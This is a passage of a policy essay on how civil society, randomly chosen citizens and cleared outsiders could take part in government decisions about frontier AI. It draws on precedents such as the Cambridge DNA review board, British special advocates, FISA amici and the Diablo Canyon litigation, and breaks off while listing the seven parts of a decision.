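The best-known case of laypeople judging a dangerous technology took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genetic material from different organisms. Some biologists feared that altered bacteria would escape and cause disease. The city council held two hearings before overflow audiences, and at the second, on 7 July, it voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The moratorium covered experiments that the National Institutes of Health assigned to P3 and P4 laboratories, the two most secure of four levels.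 The council also voted to create a review board.

James Sullivan, the city manager, explained in a letter to the council how he chose the panel's members (City of Cambridge, 1976). Some people had wanted supporters, opponents and a few neutral citizens, but Sullivan thought the two camps would spend their time trying to sway the neutrals. Others had wanted scientists, but the city was involved only because scientists disagreed, and he doubted he could find any without preconceived views. He therefore approached residents "from different walks of life". The nine included a former mayor who ran a business, a structural engineer, a nun who served as secretary to a hospital's board, and Sheldon Krimsky, a policy scholar at Tufts University. The panel was less "lay" than its reputation suggests, since it also had the city's health commissioner, a specialist in infectious diseases and a public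 health nurse.

Sullivan asked them only whether P3 research in Cambridge might harm public health. They could hire scientific consultants with his approval and ask Harvard and MIT for reports from their safety committees. Cramer reported at the time, in *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel*, that they had two months. They took about four, and the council extended the moratorium while they worked. The members read the NIH guidelines and heard scientists from both sides. At one long session they staged a mock trial in which each side presented its case and questioned the other.

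In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with extra conditions. It wanted weaker strains of bacteria than the guidelines sometimes required, and monitoring for any that escaped. The council wrote the recommendations into a city ordinance the following month. According to the National Library of Medicine, the city's rules went beyond the federal ones by requiring safety training for laboratory workers and places for technicians on the universities' safety committees. A citizens' committee then took over supervision, and three former board members advised it (Dahl (1977), *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals*).

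Scientists on both sides of the dispute over the research praised the board. George Wald, a prominent opponent, said that it had educated itself well and "exercised sober judgement", and Matthew Meselson, a biochemist on the other side, was also impressed, according to The Harvard Crimson. Their praise is better evidence that the process was fair than that the verdict was right. But the verdict has also held up, since the feared epidemics never happened and NIH relaxed its own rules over the following years.

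The way members were chosen is the part of the board's design least worth copying. One official, Sullivan, picked everybody, and this worked largely because he had no stake in the research. An official who has already promised a company early approval, or promised a president a tough response, could use the same method to fill a panel with friends. The board also worked in public, with no enemy who might exploit the evidence, and the moratorium kept experiments from going ahead before it finished. An AI panel could work under similar conditions while helping to write rules, but rarely while a model is under review.

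### Outsiders on biosafety committees

American institutions that receive NIH money for recombinant DNA research must have a biosafety committee to review it. NIH has required these committees to include outsiders since 1978. Each committee must now have at least five members, including at least two who have no other tie to the institution and who represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. A local public health official could fill one of these places. But the institution appoints the outsiders, so a university chooses the people who are supposed to watch it. The Cambridge board had proposed a better arrangement, in which each university committee would include a community representative approved by a city health board.

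The evidence on how well the committees work is discouraging. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked several hundred of them for their meeting minutes. Many sent nothing useful, and some appeared never to have met. The group was a critic of the system, but anyone could check that the minutes were missing. NIH had required institutions to release minutes on request, and since June 2025 it has required them to post the minutes online.

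This evidence concerns whole committees and doesn't isolate what the outside members contributed, but it suggests that a membership rule achieves little by itself. Two conscientious outsiders cannot check a committee that does not meet, and without minutes nobody else can tell whether they tried. An AI process that reserves seats for civil society should therefore also publish who attended and, where secrecy allows, what they advised.

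### The Homeland Security AI board

The United States has had a high-level AI board with civil society members. Biden's 2023 order told the Secretary of Homeland Security to set up an advisory committee on AI in critical infrastructure, with experts from "the private sector, academia, and government". That list did not include civil society, but Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas added civil society members when he named the 22 members of the committee, called the AI Safety and Security Board, in April 2024.

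Thirteen of them were chief executives of companies. They included Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Jensen Huang, Satya Nadella and Sundar Pichai, as well as the heads of Delta Air Lines, Occidental Petroleum and the arms maker Northrop Grumman. Three were public officials, namely the governor of Maryland, the mayor of Seattle and the president's science adviser. The remaining six came from nonprofits and universities:

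- Alexandra Reeve Givens, Center for Democracy and Technology
- Damon Hewitt, Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law
- Maya Wiley, Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights
- Rumman Chowdhury, Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that tests AI systems
- Nicol Turner Lee, Brookings Institution
- Fei-Fei Li, Stanford University

Companies thus had 59% of the seats and civil society had 27%. A stricter count of civil society would be lower, because Li launched an AI start-up, World Labs, in 2024 and several of the other organisations have accepted donations from technology companies. Nobody on the board specifically represented patients, customers or workers, although the civil rights groups could speak for some of them.

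Mayorkas made these choices himself. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 normally requires advisory committees to balance points of view and open most meetings to the public. The order created the board under a different statute, which lets the Secretary exempt a committee from the 1972 act. The European Union's advisory forum on AI, by contrast, must by law balance commercial and non-commercial interests.

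The board's main product was a framework that the department published in November 2024. It sets out voluntary responsibilities for cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. Civil society leaders could help write this general guidance, but the board had no part in deciding whether to restrict any particular model. The board lasted nine months, until January 2025, when Trump rescinded the order behind it and the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees.

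### What happens when randomly chosen citizens discuss AI

In five ordinary national polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). The answers give officials little help in setting a threshold, because nobody asked respondents to weigh a delay against drawbacks such as slower repairs to hospital software.

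The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s to learn what people would think after considering an issue properly. Organisers survey a random sample, give the participants balanced reading material, and have them discuss it in small groups and question competing experts. Then they survey the participants again. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), average opinions often change substantially, and on complex policy questions people who began far apart may move closer together.

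In 2017, South Korea's government asked a panel of 471 citizens whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Support for finishing them rose from 37% to 57% of the panel, and the government resumed construction. Most of the increase came from undecided people making up their minds. Among participants who took a side, support was 57.0% at the start and 59.2% at the end, according to figures in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026). The same study tested whether AI agents built from real survey responses could stand in for the panel. After the agents debated, support for finishing the reactors ranged from only 31% to 49% across four sets of simulated citizens. Each set would have produced the opposite advice, so officials can't yet rely on simulations to replace a real panel.

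Two recent exercises applied the method to AI. In October 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab consulted 202 people from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado about the proposals in Colorado's AI law, which covers algorithms that make decisions about people (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*). The lab compared them with control groups to separate the effect of the discussion from that of other influences, such as a news story in the same week. The next month it ran a forum on AI agents for 503 people in India and the United States, together with Meta, Microsoft and other companies. The forum's guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them (Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*). These are reasonable questions for a company designing a product, but a regulator would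 also need to ask which agents nobody should release, and a company has little reason to put that on the agenda.

In an earlier forum of the same type, on chatbots, people who had never used a chatbot began much less willing to let one be offensive than people who had. After the discussions, the gaps between users and non-users had generally narrowed, with both groups moving towards each other (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2024). Such agreement helps an official who needs a rule that most people can accept, though it doesn't make the rule correct.

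A change in the average can also hide growing disagreement. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) therefore used several measures in a workshop on AI governance with vTaiwan, a Taiwanese project for public consultation. The researchers used an online survey to find statements on which groups differed, and participants then discussed five of them. For each statement, the researchers counted how many people changed their minds and divided the standard deviation of opinions after the discussion by the standard deviation before it. A result below 1 means that opinions converged, even if the average did not change.

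Taiwan has also shown how to recruit a panel quickly. In 2024 the government sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers, asking what to do about fraudulent online advertisements made with AI. From the people who responded, organisers chose 447 who statistically matched the population. They sat in tables of ten, and an idea advanced only if the person proposing it could persuade the rest of the table (Tang). People who choose to respond to a text message about AI are probably more interested in it than those who don't, and matching them by age and region does not remove that difference. Organisers could reduce it by asking respondents about their attitudes to AI at the start and balancing the panel on the answers.

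### Landemore's assembly on the pace of frontier AI

In September 2026, Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang proposed a randomly selected citizens' assembly in their essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026). The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments.

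Landemore and Tang draw their argument from game theory. They think the AI race is a stag hunt, though people often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. They all prefer the stag, and a hunter leaves only for fear that another will. In the AI race, the stag is a slowdown long enough to make frontier AI safe. If the race is a stag hunt, no world government has to force anyone to cooperate, but each side needs assurance that the others are holding back. That requires verification and a witness they all believe.

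Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Landemore and Tang reply that evaluators cannot reassure a rival government if the companies engage them and set the thresholds they judge against. Gabriela Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official, similarly asks how these evaluators will be selected. Citizens chosen by lot would have no such tie to a company.

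In August, Landemore had already proposed a way to build up to a global assembly in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. It would start with a mass consultation in which AI models ask people what they want from the technology and draft a statement within months. People would then test and revise the draft in online discussions moderated by AI. National assemblies would follow, and a final global assembly could ratify the text, change it or replace it. The final text would have no legal force, but governments might damage their reputations by ignoring it, as they do when they ignore the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

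The case for an assembly on pace depends heavily on the race being a stag hunt, in which each side would prefer to slow down if it trusted the others to do the same. A government that expects a decisive and lasting advantage from winning does not see the lead as the lesser prize. In September, Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI, wins" (quoted by Hendrix). If he means it, assurance about China would not change his mind, even from a credible witness. The stag hunt describes the companies better, since Altman took only hours to endorse Amodei's call for a slower pace.

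Independence from governments would also be hard to achieve. Someone would have to draw names in China, and Chinese participants would need to be able to speak freely and go home safely. The European Union has shown that an assembly can work across borders. About 150 randomly selected people from all 27 member states spent three months discussing democracy, with AI among the topics, and gave the European Commission 23 recommendations (Calea Europeană's *Cetățenii europeni propun 23 de recomandări pentru consolidarea democrației în UE*). But the Commission wanted their advice and could guarantee their safety, and no equivalent body exists at the global level.

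Using AI models for the early steps creates problems, some of which Landemore acknowledges. The models' outputs often reflect more extreme values than those of the average person in the countries studied, and the companies that own the models would run the consultation. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) found that telling people AI would be involved made them less willing to take part, and that the effect depended on their attitudes to AI. An AI-run consultation about AI could therefore deter sceptics, whose views are most needed.

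Other critics doubt that assemblies deserve so much attention. An essay on AI and democracy from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that researchers focus too narrowly on random selection and deliberation and should study lasting publics, the groups that keep influencing politics after a meeting ends. Unlike an assembly, a union or consumer group is still there when officials ignore the advice. Even DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies and counts more than 1,000 similar processes worldwide, accepts that they are slow, costly and hard to scale.

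Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, proposes a more modest role for assemblies. They would say how much risk society should accept, set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and later judge whether officials kept to them. They would not diagnose incidents or choose the response. This seems the best use of random selection in escalation decisions, and a single government could try it without waiting for Beijing. The role also suits decisions about pace, if the assembly decides what would justify a slowdown and specialists establish whether those conditions exist.

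### Nomination, terms and pay

No single method suits all three kinds of participant, so a standing panel could use a different one for each. Expert organisations would apply through an open call, affected communities would choose their own delegates, and a lottery would fill the remaining seats. A body outside the deciding department, such as a parliamentary committee or an audit office, should run the process and publish the names of all applicants and of those selected. If security officials may reject a candidate during vetting, they should have to give that body their reasons, so that vetting does not become a second, hidden selection.

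*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) offers a useful model for the lottery places, although its purpose is different. It proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would choose three sets of principles for AI models. Companies wanting federal contracts would have to train their models on one of these sets. Members would serve for two years after a three-month briefing, which is enough time to learn the subject but short enough to limit friendships with the people they supervise. AI experts in government and industry would compile the briefing. Since this lets the two most interested parties introduce members to the subject, critics of both should choose part of the material.

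Two-year terms would also suit expert and community members, with half ending each year so that the panel always has experienced people. The official the panel advises should not be able to remove a member for giving unwelcome advice. The body that runs the selection should hold the power to dismiss members, for stated reasons such as a breach of secrecy.

Unpaid seats favour organisations that can spare a salaried employee. A hospital porter or a freelance translator would lose income by attending. France paid members of its Citizens' Convention for Climate the same rate as jurors, which is a sensible minimum. A panel that meets at short notice should also cover childcare and compensate employers. The money should come from a public budget that the department making the decision does not control.

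### Conflicts of interest

AI money reaches civil society through companies' direct grants to nonprofits, which are easy to identify, and through investors' donations, which are harder to classify. Some of the largest donors to AI safety work have also invested in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021, is a major donor to AI safety groups. Dustin Moskovitz, another early investor in Anthropic, is the main funder of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), one of the largest grantmakers in the field. The OpenAI Foundation also owns a large stake in OpenAI. A group with such a funder may criticise the company freely, but outsiders can't be sure that it does.

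Excluding everyone with any such link would remove many of the people who understand frontier models best. Ignoring the links would let a company and its investors fill several chairs at the same table. A reasonable compromise is to treat different links differently:

- Employees of frontier developers, and people who own shares or options in one directly, may give evidence but may not hold a civil society seat. Ordinary pension and index funds do not count.
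- An organisation that gets more than 5% of its income from AI developers may likewise give evidence but not hold a seat.
- An organisation that depends on an investor in a developer, or on a foundation whose wealth is mainly that developer's shares, may hold a seat but must withdraw from decisions about that developer and its direct competitors.
- Every member declares the past three years' funding, consulting work and job offers, and the selecting body publishes the declarations.
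- Members may not work for a developer whose model they reviewed until a year after leaving.

The 5% line is a judgement, and a government could defend 2% or 10%. Setting the line before anyone applies matters more than the exact figure, because officials could otherwise find conflicts only in the critics they dislike. The distinction between giving evidence and deciding comes from biosafety. Under the NIH guidelines, a committee member who works on a project or has a direct financial interest in it may provide information but may not take part in the review.

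Opponents of the companies can have conflicts of interest too. Public Citizen is suing five developers to stop them from building more capable systems, and a seat on a panel reviewing one of their models could give it evidence for the case. It should withdraw from such reviews while the suit continues, but it could still help write general rules, where its views about acceptable risk are a reason to include it.

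## Giving participants access to secret information

A government can choose a panel fairly and still leave it powerless by withholding the evidence. In a decision about a frontier model, the government classifies some of the evidence, such as the benchmark under Executive Order 14409, and the developer keeps some as trade secrets, such as how it trained the model. Using the model is no substitute for seeing this evidence, because a trusted partner may work with a model for weeks without learning why officials thought it dangerous.

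### Five routes to the evidence

Full clearance lets an outsider participate most fully. A cleared specialist can read the test results, question the officials who produced them and join the debate in person. But whoever controls a document must first agree that the specialist's role requires it. American clearance holders also sign lifelong secrecy agreements and may have to submit later writing on the subject for government approval. This is a serious burden for an academic who studies how AI systems break into networks, because even a paper drawn from public sources might need approval.

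A cleared advocate is a vetted outsider who sees secret evidence and argues for people who are not allowed to see it. For example, if officials planned to withdraw a model that hospitals relied on, the hospitals could tell the advocate how they used it. The advocate could then test the secret case for withdrawal in a closed meeting.

A protective order lets named people read particular documents for one case, and they face punishment if they pass anything on. A non-disclosure agreement does much the same by contract. These arrangements suit commercial secrets best, such as the confidential procurement data that citizens saw in the American programme to destroy chemical weapons. Someone reading classified documents under a protective order normally still needs a security clearance.

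A gist is an unclassified summary of secret material, detailed enough for someone to respond to the material. It is the only practical way to inform a large group, and recipients can discuss it with anyone. However, officials write the gist, and recipients cannot see what the officials left out.

The remaining option is to appoint an independent reviewer with permanent security clearance, who examines many decisions over several years and reports publicly. Such a reviewer can notice patterns that someone given access for a single case would miss.

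| Route | What the participant may see | What the participant may say | What the participant may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full clearance | Secret documents that the role requires | Nothing secret; later writing may need approval | Question officials and advise before the decision |
| Cleared advocate | Secret evidence in one case | Little or nothing to the people represented after reading it | Test the evidence and argue for those people |
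| Protective order or non-disclosure agreement | Specified documents | Only what the order or contract allows | Use the documents in that case |
| Gist | A summary that officials write | Anything in it | Respond with facts and arguments |
| Independent reviewer | Secret records across many decisions | Conclusions in public reports, without secret details | Investigate and recommend changes |

### British special advocates

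In 1996, in a case about a man Britain wanted to deport, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that ministers could not escape effective control by the courts just by invoking national security. It pointed to a Canadian procedure in which a security-cleared lawyer questioned the state's witnesses without the person concerned present. Britain adopted a similar system of "special advocates" for deportation cases and later used it for control orders, which restricted the liberty of terrorism suspects. To make a control order, a minister needed only reasonable grounds for suspicion and a belief that the order was necessary to protect the public.

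The Court of Appeal described the advocate's work in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AHK and Others*, a 2009 ruling. The advocate takes instructions from the person affected, considers whether the government should disclose more documents or a gist, tests the evidence and argues before the judge. But the advocate may take instructions only before seeing the secret material. After that, the two may communicate only with the court's permission, because even a question can reveal a secret. For example, a suspect whose advocate asks about one weekend in March can guess that they were under surveillance then.

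The harm done by the ban became clear in the House of Lords' *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009), usually known as AF (No 3). The government openly alleged that AF, a dual British and Libyan national, had links with Islamist extremists. He showed that his links with the people it named were innocent, but the real case against him was in the secret evidence. A judge who reconsidered the case in 2008 found that the special advocates had done everything they reasonably could, but that their efforts had been ineffective without AF's instructions. An advocate can expose contradictions and question a source's reliability, but needs the client to explain where he was and why.

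Judges disagreed about whether AF therefore had a right to know more. When the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered his case in 2007, Lord Hoffmann thought special advocates gave enough protection by themselves, while Lord Bingham thought a fair hearing required telling people enough to answer the case against them. Some judges read the majority's view as allowing complete secrecy when the evidence was so strong that disclosure could make no difference. Lord Justice Sedley, dissenting in the Court of Appeal, replied that it is very easy to find a case unanswerable after hearing only one side.

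The European court ruled in February 2009 on how much the government must disclose, and nine Law Lords applied the ruling that June. The government must tell a person under a control order enough about the allegations for them to instruct the special advocate effectively. It may still withhold the details and sources of the evidence. But if it discloses only general assertions, and its case rests solely or decisively on secret material, the hearing is unfair however strong that material is.

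The European court gave the example of a suspect accused of attending a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates. The suspect can offer an alibi without learning who reported him. One of the men in the 2009 case, AE, was told instead that he had a "considerable jihadi pedigree", which he could do little more than deny.

Lord Phillips, who gave the leading judgment, believed that good judges and advocates could have applied the "makes no difference" approach without much risk of injustice, despite the secrecy. He still supported the new rule because judges cannot always tell an overwhelming case from a misunderstanding that the suspect could clear up, because people who suffer sanctions without an explanation will resent them, and because the public should not have to take justice on trust.

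The rule had force because a minister could not rely on information that he was required to disclose but refused to. The government gave up its control orders against AF and AE rather than reveal more. The rule's main danger is that a state may have to abandon a justified measure to protect a source. But officials' first claim about what they must hide is often too broad. Baroness Hale observed in 2007 that authorities elsewhere, when pushed, found they could disclose more than they had first thought.

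The training camp example suggests how specific a gist about AI should be. "This model presents a national security risk" is a general assertion. Suppose officials instead told hospitals that, in a test, the model had broken into a particular brand of patient records system within an hour. A hospital could reply that it had replaced that system last year, or that it needed six weeks to replace it. Officials could still keep secret the flaw that the model had exploited.

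Civil society groups could not rely on AF (No 3) to claim such a gist, because the ruling protects individuals facing severe restrictions. In 2011 Britain's Supreme Court declined to extend the guarantee to Kashif Tariq, an immigration officer who sued for discrimination after losing his security clearance. A group that only wants to comment on a model has a weaker claim than he did, so a legislature would have to make the gist a legal right within the process. Companies may already have more protection. In 2014 an American appeals court held that Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that the president had ordered to sell its wind farm projects, was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence.

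### Outside advisers to the American surveillance court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves American surveillance for foreign intelligence, usually after hearing only from the government. In 2015, two years after Edward Snowden's disclosures, Congress required the court to keep a list of outside advisers, called amici curiae ("friends of the court"). Unlike a special advocate, an amicus has no client, so there is no need for a contact ban, but the amicus also can't get facts from anyone affected by the surveillance.

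The court must appoint an amicus when it thinks a request presents a novel or significant interpretation of the law, unless it formally finds an appointment inappropriate. It may also appoint one in any other case. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counted seven appointments in 2024, shared among five people. They included two experienced people who were not ordinary representatives of the public: David Kris, who had once run the Justice Department's national security division, and Marc Zwillinger, who had represented Yahoo when it challenged surveillance orders.

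Appointments are rare compared with the court's workload. Even if each of the seven had concerned a separate application, amici would have taken part in only 2% of the 352 applications the court received that year. Judges can question an ordinary application by themselves. In 2025, the court modified 82 of 257 proposed applications for surveillance or searches, denied 15 in part and denied three completely (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026). An outside lawyer adds more when the government proposes a new reading of the law that could govern thousands of later cases.

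In April 2024 Congress extended the duty to Section 702, a programme under which the government obtains the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies. Each year the court reviews certifications, which set out what kinds of intelligence the government may collect, and the procedures for handling the data. It does not approve each target in advance. The court must now appoint an amicus for these reviews unless it finds that doing so would be inappropriate or probably cause undue delay. It made no such finding in 2024.

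The court used amici again the following year, when the government wanted to collect intelligence on the international drug trade. The amici assessed how the government's legal interpretations would affect its handling procedures, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The court approved the drug certification in April 2025 (ODNI, *Annual Statistical Transparency Report*, 2026). Outsiders cannot tell from the approval whether the amici changed any of the terms.

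The future of the 2024 duty is uncertain because Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, after Congress failed to act (CBS News, *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring*, 2026). Collection continues under certifications that the court approved in March and that run into 2027 (Laperruque, *Stop the FISA Fearmongering and Allow Fair Votes on Reforms*, 2026). By 18 November, lawmakers had not decided whether to include a renewal in the annual defence bill (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026). Without a renewal, the court will presumably have no new certifications to review, and the duty will have nothing to apply to.

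Two features of the system would work well for AI. The first is a rule, set in advance, that brings in an outsider when officials do something new. Officials might have to bring in an outsider the first time they apply a threshold to a new type of ability, or before they withdraw a model that the public already uses. The second is a record of refusals. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* must name every amicus and give the number of times the court found an appointment inappropriate. If an AI agency often pleaded urgency to avoid appointing anyone, a similar count would show this without revealing any secret information.

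### The Mothers for Peace and the closed hearing

San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a California nonprofit, spent years trying to take part in a decision about terrorism risk at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. In December 2001 the plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, applied to store used nuclear fuel there in up to 140 steel and concrete casks. Mothers for Peace, the Sierra Club and a local resident asked for a hearing in July 2002. They wanted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to study what an attack on the casks would do to the surrounding area.

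The Commission refused on four grounds: that an attack was too remote a possibility, that nobody could quantify the risk, that the law did not require a worst-case analysis, and that a public environmental review was the wrong place for sensitive security matters. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected all four in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006). The judges found it hard to see how the Commission could call an attack remote and speculative while conducting a "top to bottom" review of security against one.

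The court held that security might justify changing the procedure but did not excuse the Commission from following the environmental law. It also held that people should be able to contribute information to a study even if the public could not see the results. The group won a study and a right to be heard, but the court rejected its separate claims under the Atomic Energy Act, including one for a hearing on security at the whole plant.

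In a new assessment published in 2007, the Commission's staff estimated that even the most severe plausible attack would expose the nearest resident, about 1.5 miles away, to less than 5 rem of radiation, the American annual limit for nuclear workers. The group's expert had in mind a worse attack that would set fire to the fuel and its zirconium casing and spread radioactive material over a wide area. The group inferred from the low estimate that the staff had not considered such a fire, but it could not check because the staff kept their attack scenarios secret.

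The group therefore asked for a closed hearing with protected access to the documents. The Commission refused in January 2008 and twice declined to reconsider. It thought the risk of sharing security information outweighed any benefit, even under a protective order. In *Initial Brief for Petitioner*, Curran, Spielberg and Fraser (2009) argued for the group that the Commission could hold such a hearing. They cited the Commission's own cases from 1977, which concerned the same plant, and 2004.

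The group could still argue that the staff had underestimated contaminated land and later cancers, but only for the attacks that the staff considered credible, and it did not know the details of those attacks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then rejected the argument in *Pacific Gas and Electric Co* (2008), partly because the group had offered little evidence and kept returning to the choice of scenarios. This criticism was partly fair. The staff's computer model of how radioactive material would spread was readily available software, yet the Commission found little more than a bare assertion behind the group's objection to it.

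The group lost its appeal to the Ninth Circuit in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2011). The judges ruled that the Commission could refuse a closed hearing because no statute or regulation required one, even though the Commission might have procedures for such a hearing and the group's lawyer and expert might hold the right clearances. The judges also accepted that the Commission had considered the fire scenario, because its staff knew about such fires and had assured the commissioners that the fires did not change the conclusion.

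A right to contribute is useful but limited. It forced the Commission to carry out a study that it had refused to do for years. It also had effects beyond nuclear power, since the same court later applied the Mothers for Peace rulings to a biosafety laboratory in California. According to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, the government won that case because it had taken the required "hard look" at the effects of a terrorist attack. But opponents could not test the secret reasoning themselves in either case. A law meant to let cleared outsiders take part in AI decisions should provide both clearances and a right to attend closed sessions, because a clearance is of little use without that right.

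### Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation

Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, usually a senior barrister working part-time, holds a high-level security clearance, has standing access to secret documents and can question police and intelligence officers. The reviewer must by law report on the main terrorism acts every year, and the Home Secretary must lay the reports before Parliament, which makes them public. The reviewer leaves secret details out of the reports but can still say that a power is too wide or that officials have used it badly.

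David Anderson, who held the post from 2011 to 2017, wrote a 2015 report on surveillance, *A Question of Trust*, that helped shape the law Parliament passed the following year. While Parliament was still debating that law, the government asked him whether the intelligence agencies needed powers to collect data in bulk. He assembled a small team with security clearance, including a technical expert and a barrister with experience as a special advocate, and examined about 60 secret case studies. He concluded publicly that the agencies had proved their case for most of these powers, but not yet for hacking into equipment in bulk.

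A reviewer of this kind could read every classified assessment of a frontier model and report whether officials had applied the threshold consistently. Anderson's team is a good example for AI reviews to follow, because a lawyer alone might not notice a badly designed test and an engineer alone might miss a legal power being interpreted too broadly. In *When the Guardrails Come Off*, Ryan (2026) proposed something similar for military AI after OpenAI agreed in February to provide models for classified Pentagon networks. OpenAI said it opposed mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but Ryan noted that outsiders could not check whether the safeguards in its contract worked. He wants legislators to create technical bodies with security clearance and the authority to check those safeguards.

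The British post also has weaknesses. The reviewer can only recommend, and mostly examines powers after officials have used them. Ministers appoint the reviewer, so a reviewer who wants another term has some reason not to annoy them. The closest American equivalent, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, lost the quorum it needed to act when President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members in January 2025. A fixed, non-renewable term would remove the reviewer's incentive to please ministers for the sake of reappointment, and a legal bar on dismissal without cause would help prevent removals like those in the United States, where courts allow such a bar.

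### How much leak risk outsiders add

Officials often object that every additional reader makes a leak more likely, which is true, but the size of the increase matters. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows a secret independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking it. The chance that at least one of *n* people leaks it is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the real chance per person.

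If 100 people already know the secret, the chance of a leak is about 9.5%, and adding five outsiders raises it to about 10.0%. If only five people know, adding five outsiders doubles the chance from about 0.5% to 1.0%. The outsiders add about half a percentage point in both cases, but the secret was much safer to begin with when only five people knew it. Officials who have kept a secret among five people have good reason to protect it, while officials who have already told 100 would have little basis for blaming a leak on the five outsiders.

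The result depends heavily on the assumption that outsiders are as careful as insiders. The last column shows the result if each outsider is ten times as likely to leak as an insider.

| People who already know | Chance of a leak | After adding five equally careful people | After adding five people who each have a 1% chance of leaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 10.0% | 14.0% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 5.4% |

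The model leaves out several important things. Foreign spies choose their targets, and may prefer a researcher at a small nonprofit with a poorly protected laptop to an official in a guarded building. One break-in to a shared computer can expose what everybody wrote, so leaks are not independent. The model also treats all leaks as equally harmful. An adversary would gain something from learning that an AI model had crossed a threshold, but could use a working method for attacking hospitals the same day. On the other hand, some insiders may be less likely to go to the press if they have a legitimate way to object.

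Most of these problems call for handling secret information more carefully, not for keeping it from outsiders altogether. Outsiders can read documents in a government room, on government computers, and leave their notes there. They rarely need to see a working attack to judge whether a test was fair, so officials can remove it from the file. Where the developer's employees already handle the evidence, the risk of leaks is a poor reason to withhold it from two vetted specialists, though a much better reason to withhold it from a panel of 50, whose members can work from a summary that leaves out the secret details.

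### Silence and the loss of clearance

A larger problem is that participants couldn't discuss the secret information they had seen, a restriction that already applies to briefed legislators. Suppose a patients' association sends a delegate with a security clearance to a meeting about withdrawing a model, and she comes back supporting the withdrawal. When the association's members ask why, she can say only that she saw the evidence. The restriction may even cover things she knew beforehand, because repeating them could now seem to confirm them.

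The British experience suggests that before reading anything secret, a delegate or advocate should ask the people they represent how they use the model, what they would lose without it and how soon they could replace it. A cleared official outside the deciding department could check later questions for secrets and pass them on. In British cases, the court tells the government when a special advocate asks to contact the client, which can reveal the advocate's thinking. An AI process should therefore keep such requests from the officials whose case the advocate is testing.

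Organisations can also divide the work between one person who takes the clearance and accepts the silence it requires, and a colleague who sees only the gist and continues to speak to members and the press. The two must strictly limit what they discuss with each other, and a very small group may not have enough staff. The cleared person should at least have an agreed right to state publicly whether they saw everything they asked for and whether they supported the decision. Neither statement need reveal any evidence, and the first would let the public know if documents had been withheld.

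Governments can revoke clearances, which gives them power over anyone whose role depends on one. In 1988 the United States Supreme Court ruled that a federal employment board could not review the merits of a decision to deny a clearance, and judges have generally been reluctant to second-guess such decisions since. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who had represented intelligence whistleblowers. Zaid sued, and a federal judge blocked the revocation in December, about nine months later. The access period under Executive Order 14409 is only 30 days, so an adviser who lost a clearance at the start of a review would miss it even if a court later restored the clearance.

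The official who receives the advice should therefore have no say over the adviser's clearance. A vetting agency needs the power to suspend access immediately if it finds evidence of a real security risk, but within a few days it should have to explain why to a cleared judge or another independent person who can restore access. Each adviser should also have an alternate who already holds a clearance and comes from the same organisation or constituency. Officials would then gain much less by removing a critic, because the replacement would have the same mandate.

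## Deciding what the public must be told

Only a few people will see the secret evidence in a decision about an AI model. Everyone else, from hospital managers to most members of Congress, has to rely on what the government publishes. Some parts of a decision are far more dangerous to disclose than others, but officials tend to treat publication as a single choice about the whole process.

### Seven parts of a decision

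It helps to divide a decision about a frontier model into seven parts:

- **Existence:** the fact that officials have a review process, and that they are using it on a particular model
- **Legal basis:** the law or order that gives them the power to act
- **Criteria:** the conditions under which they review a model, restrict it or give someone early access
- **Test methods:** the tasks they set the model and how they score them
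- **Evidence:** what the model did in the tests, and any intelligence about it
- **Outcome:** the measure they chose
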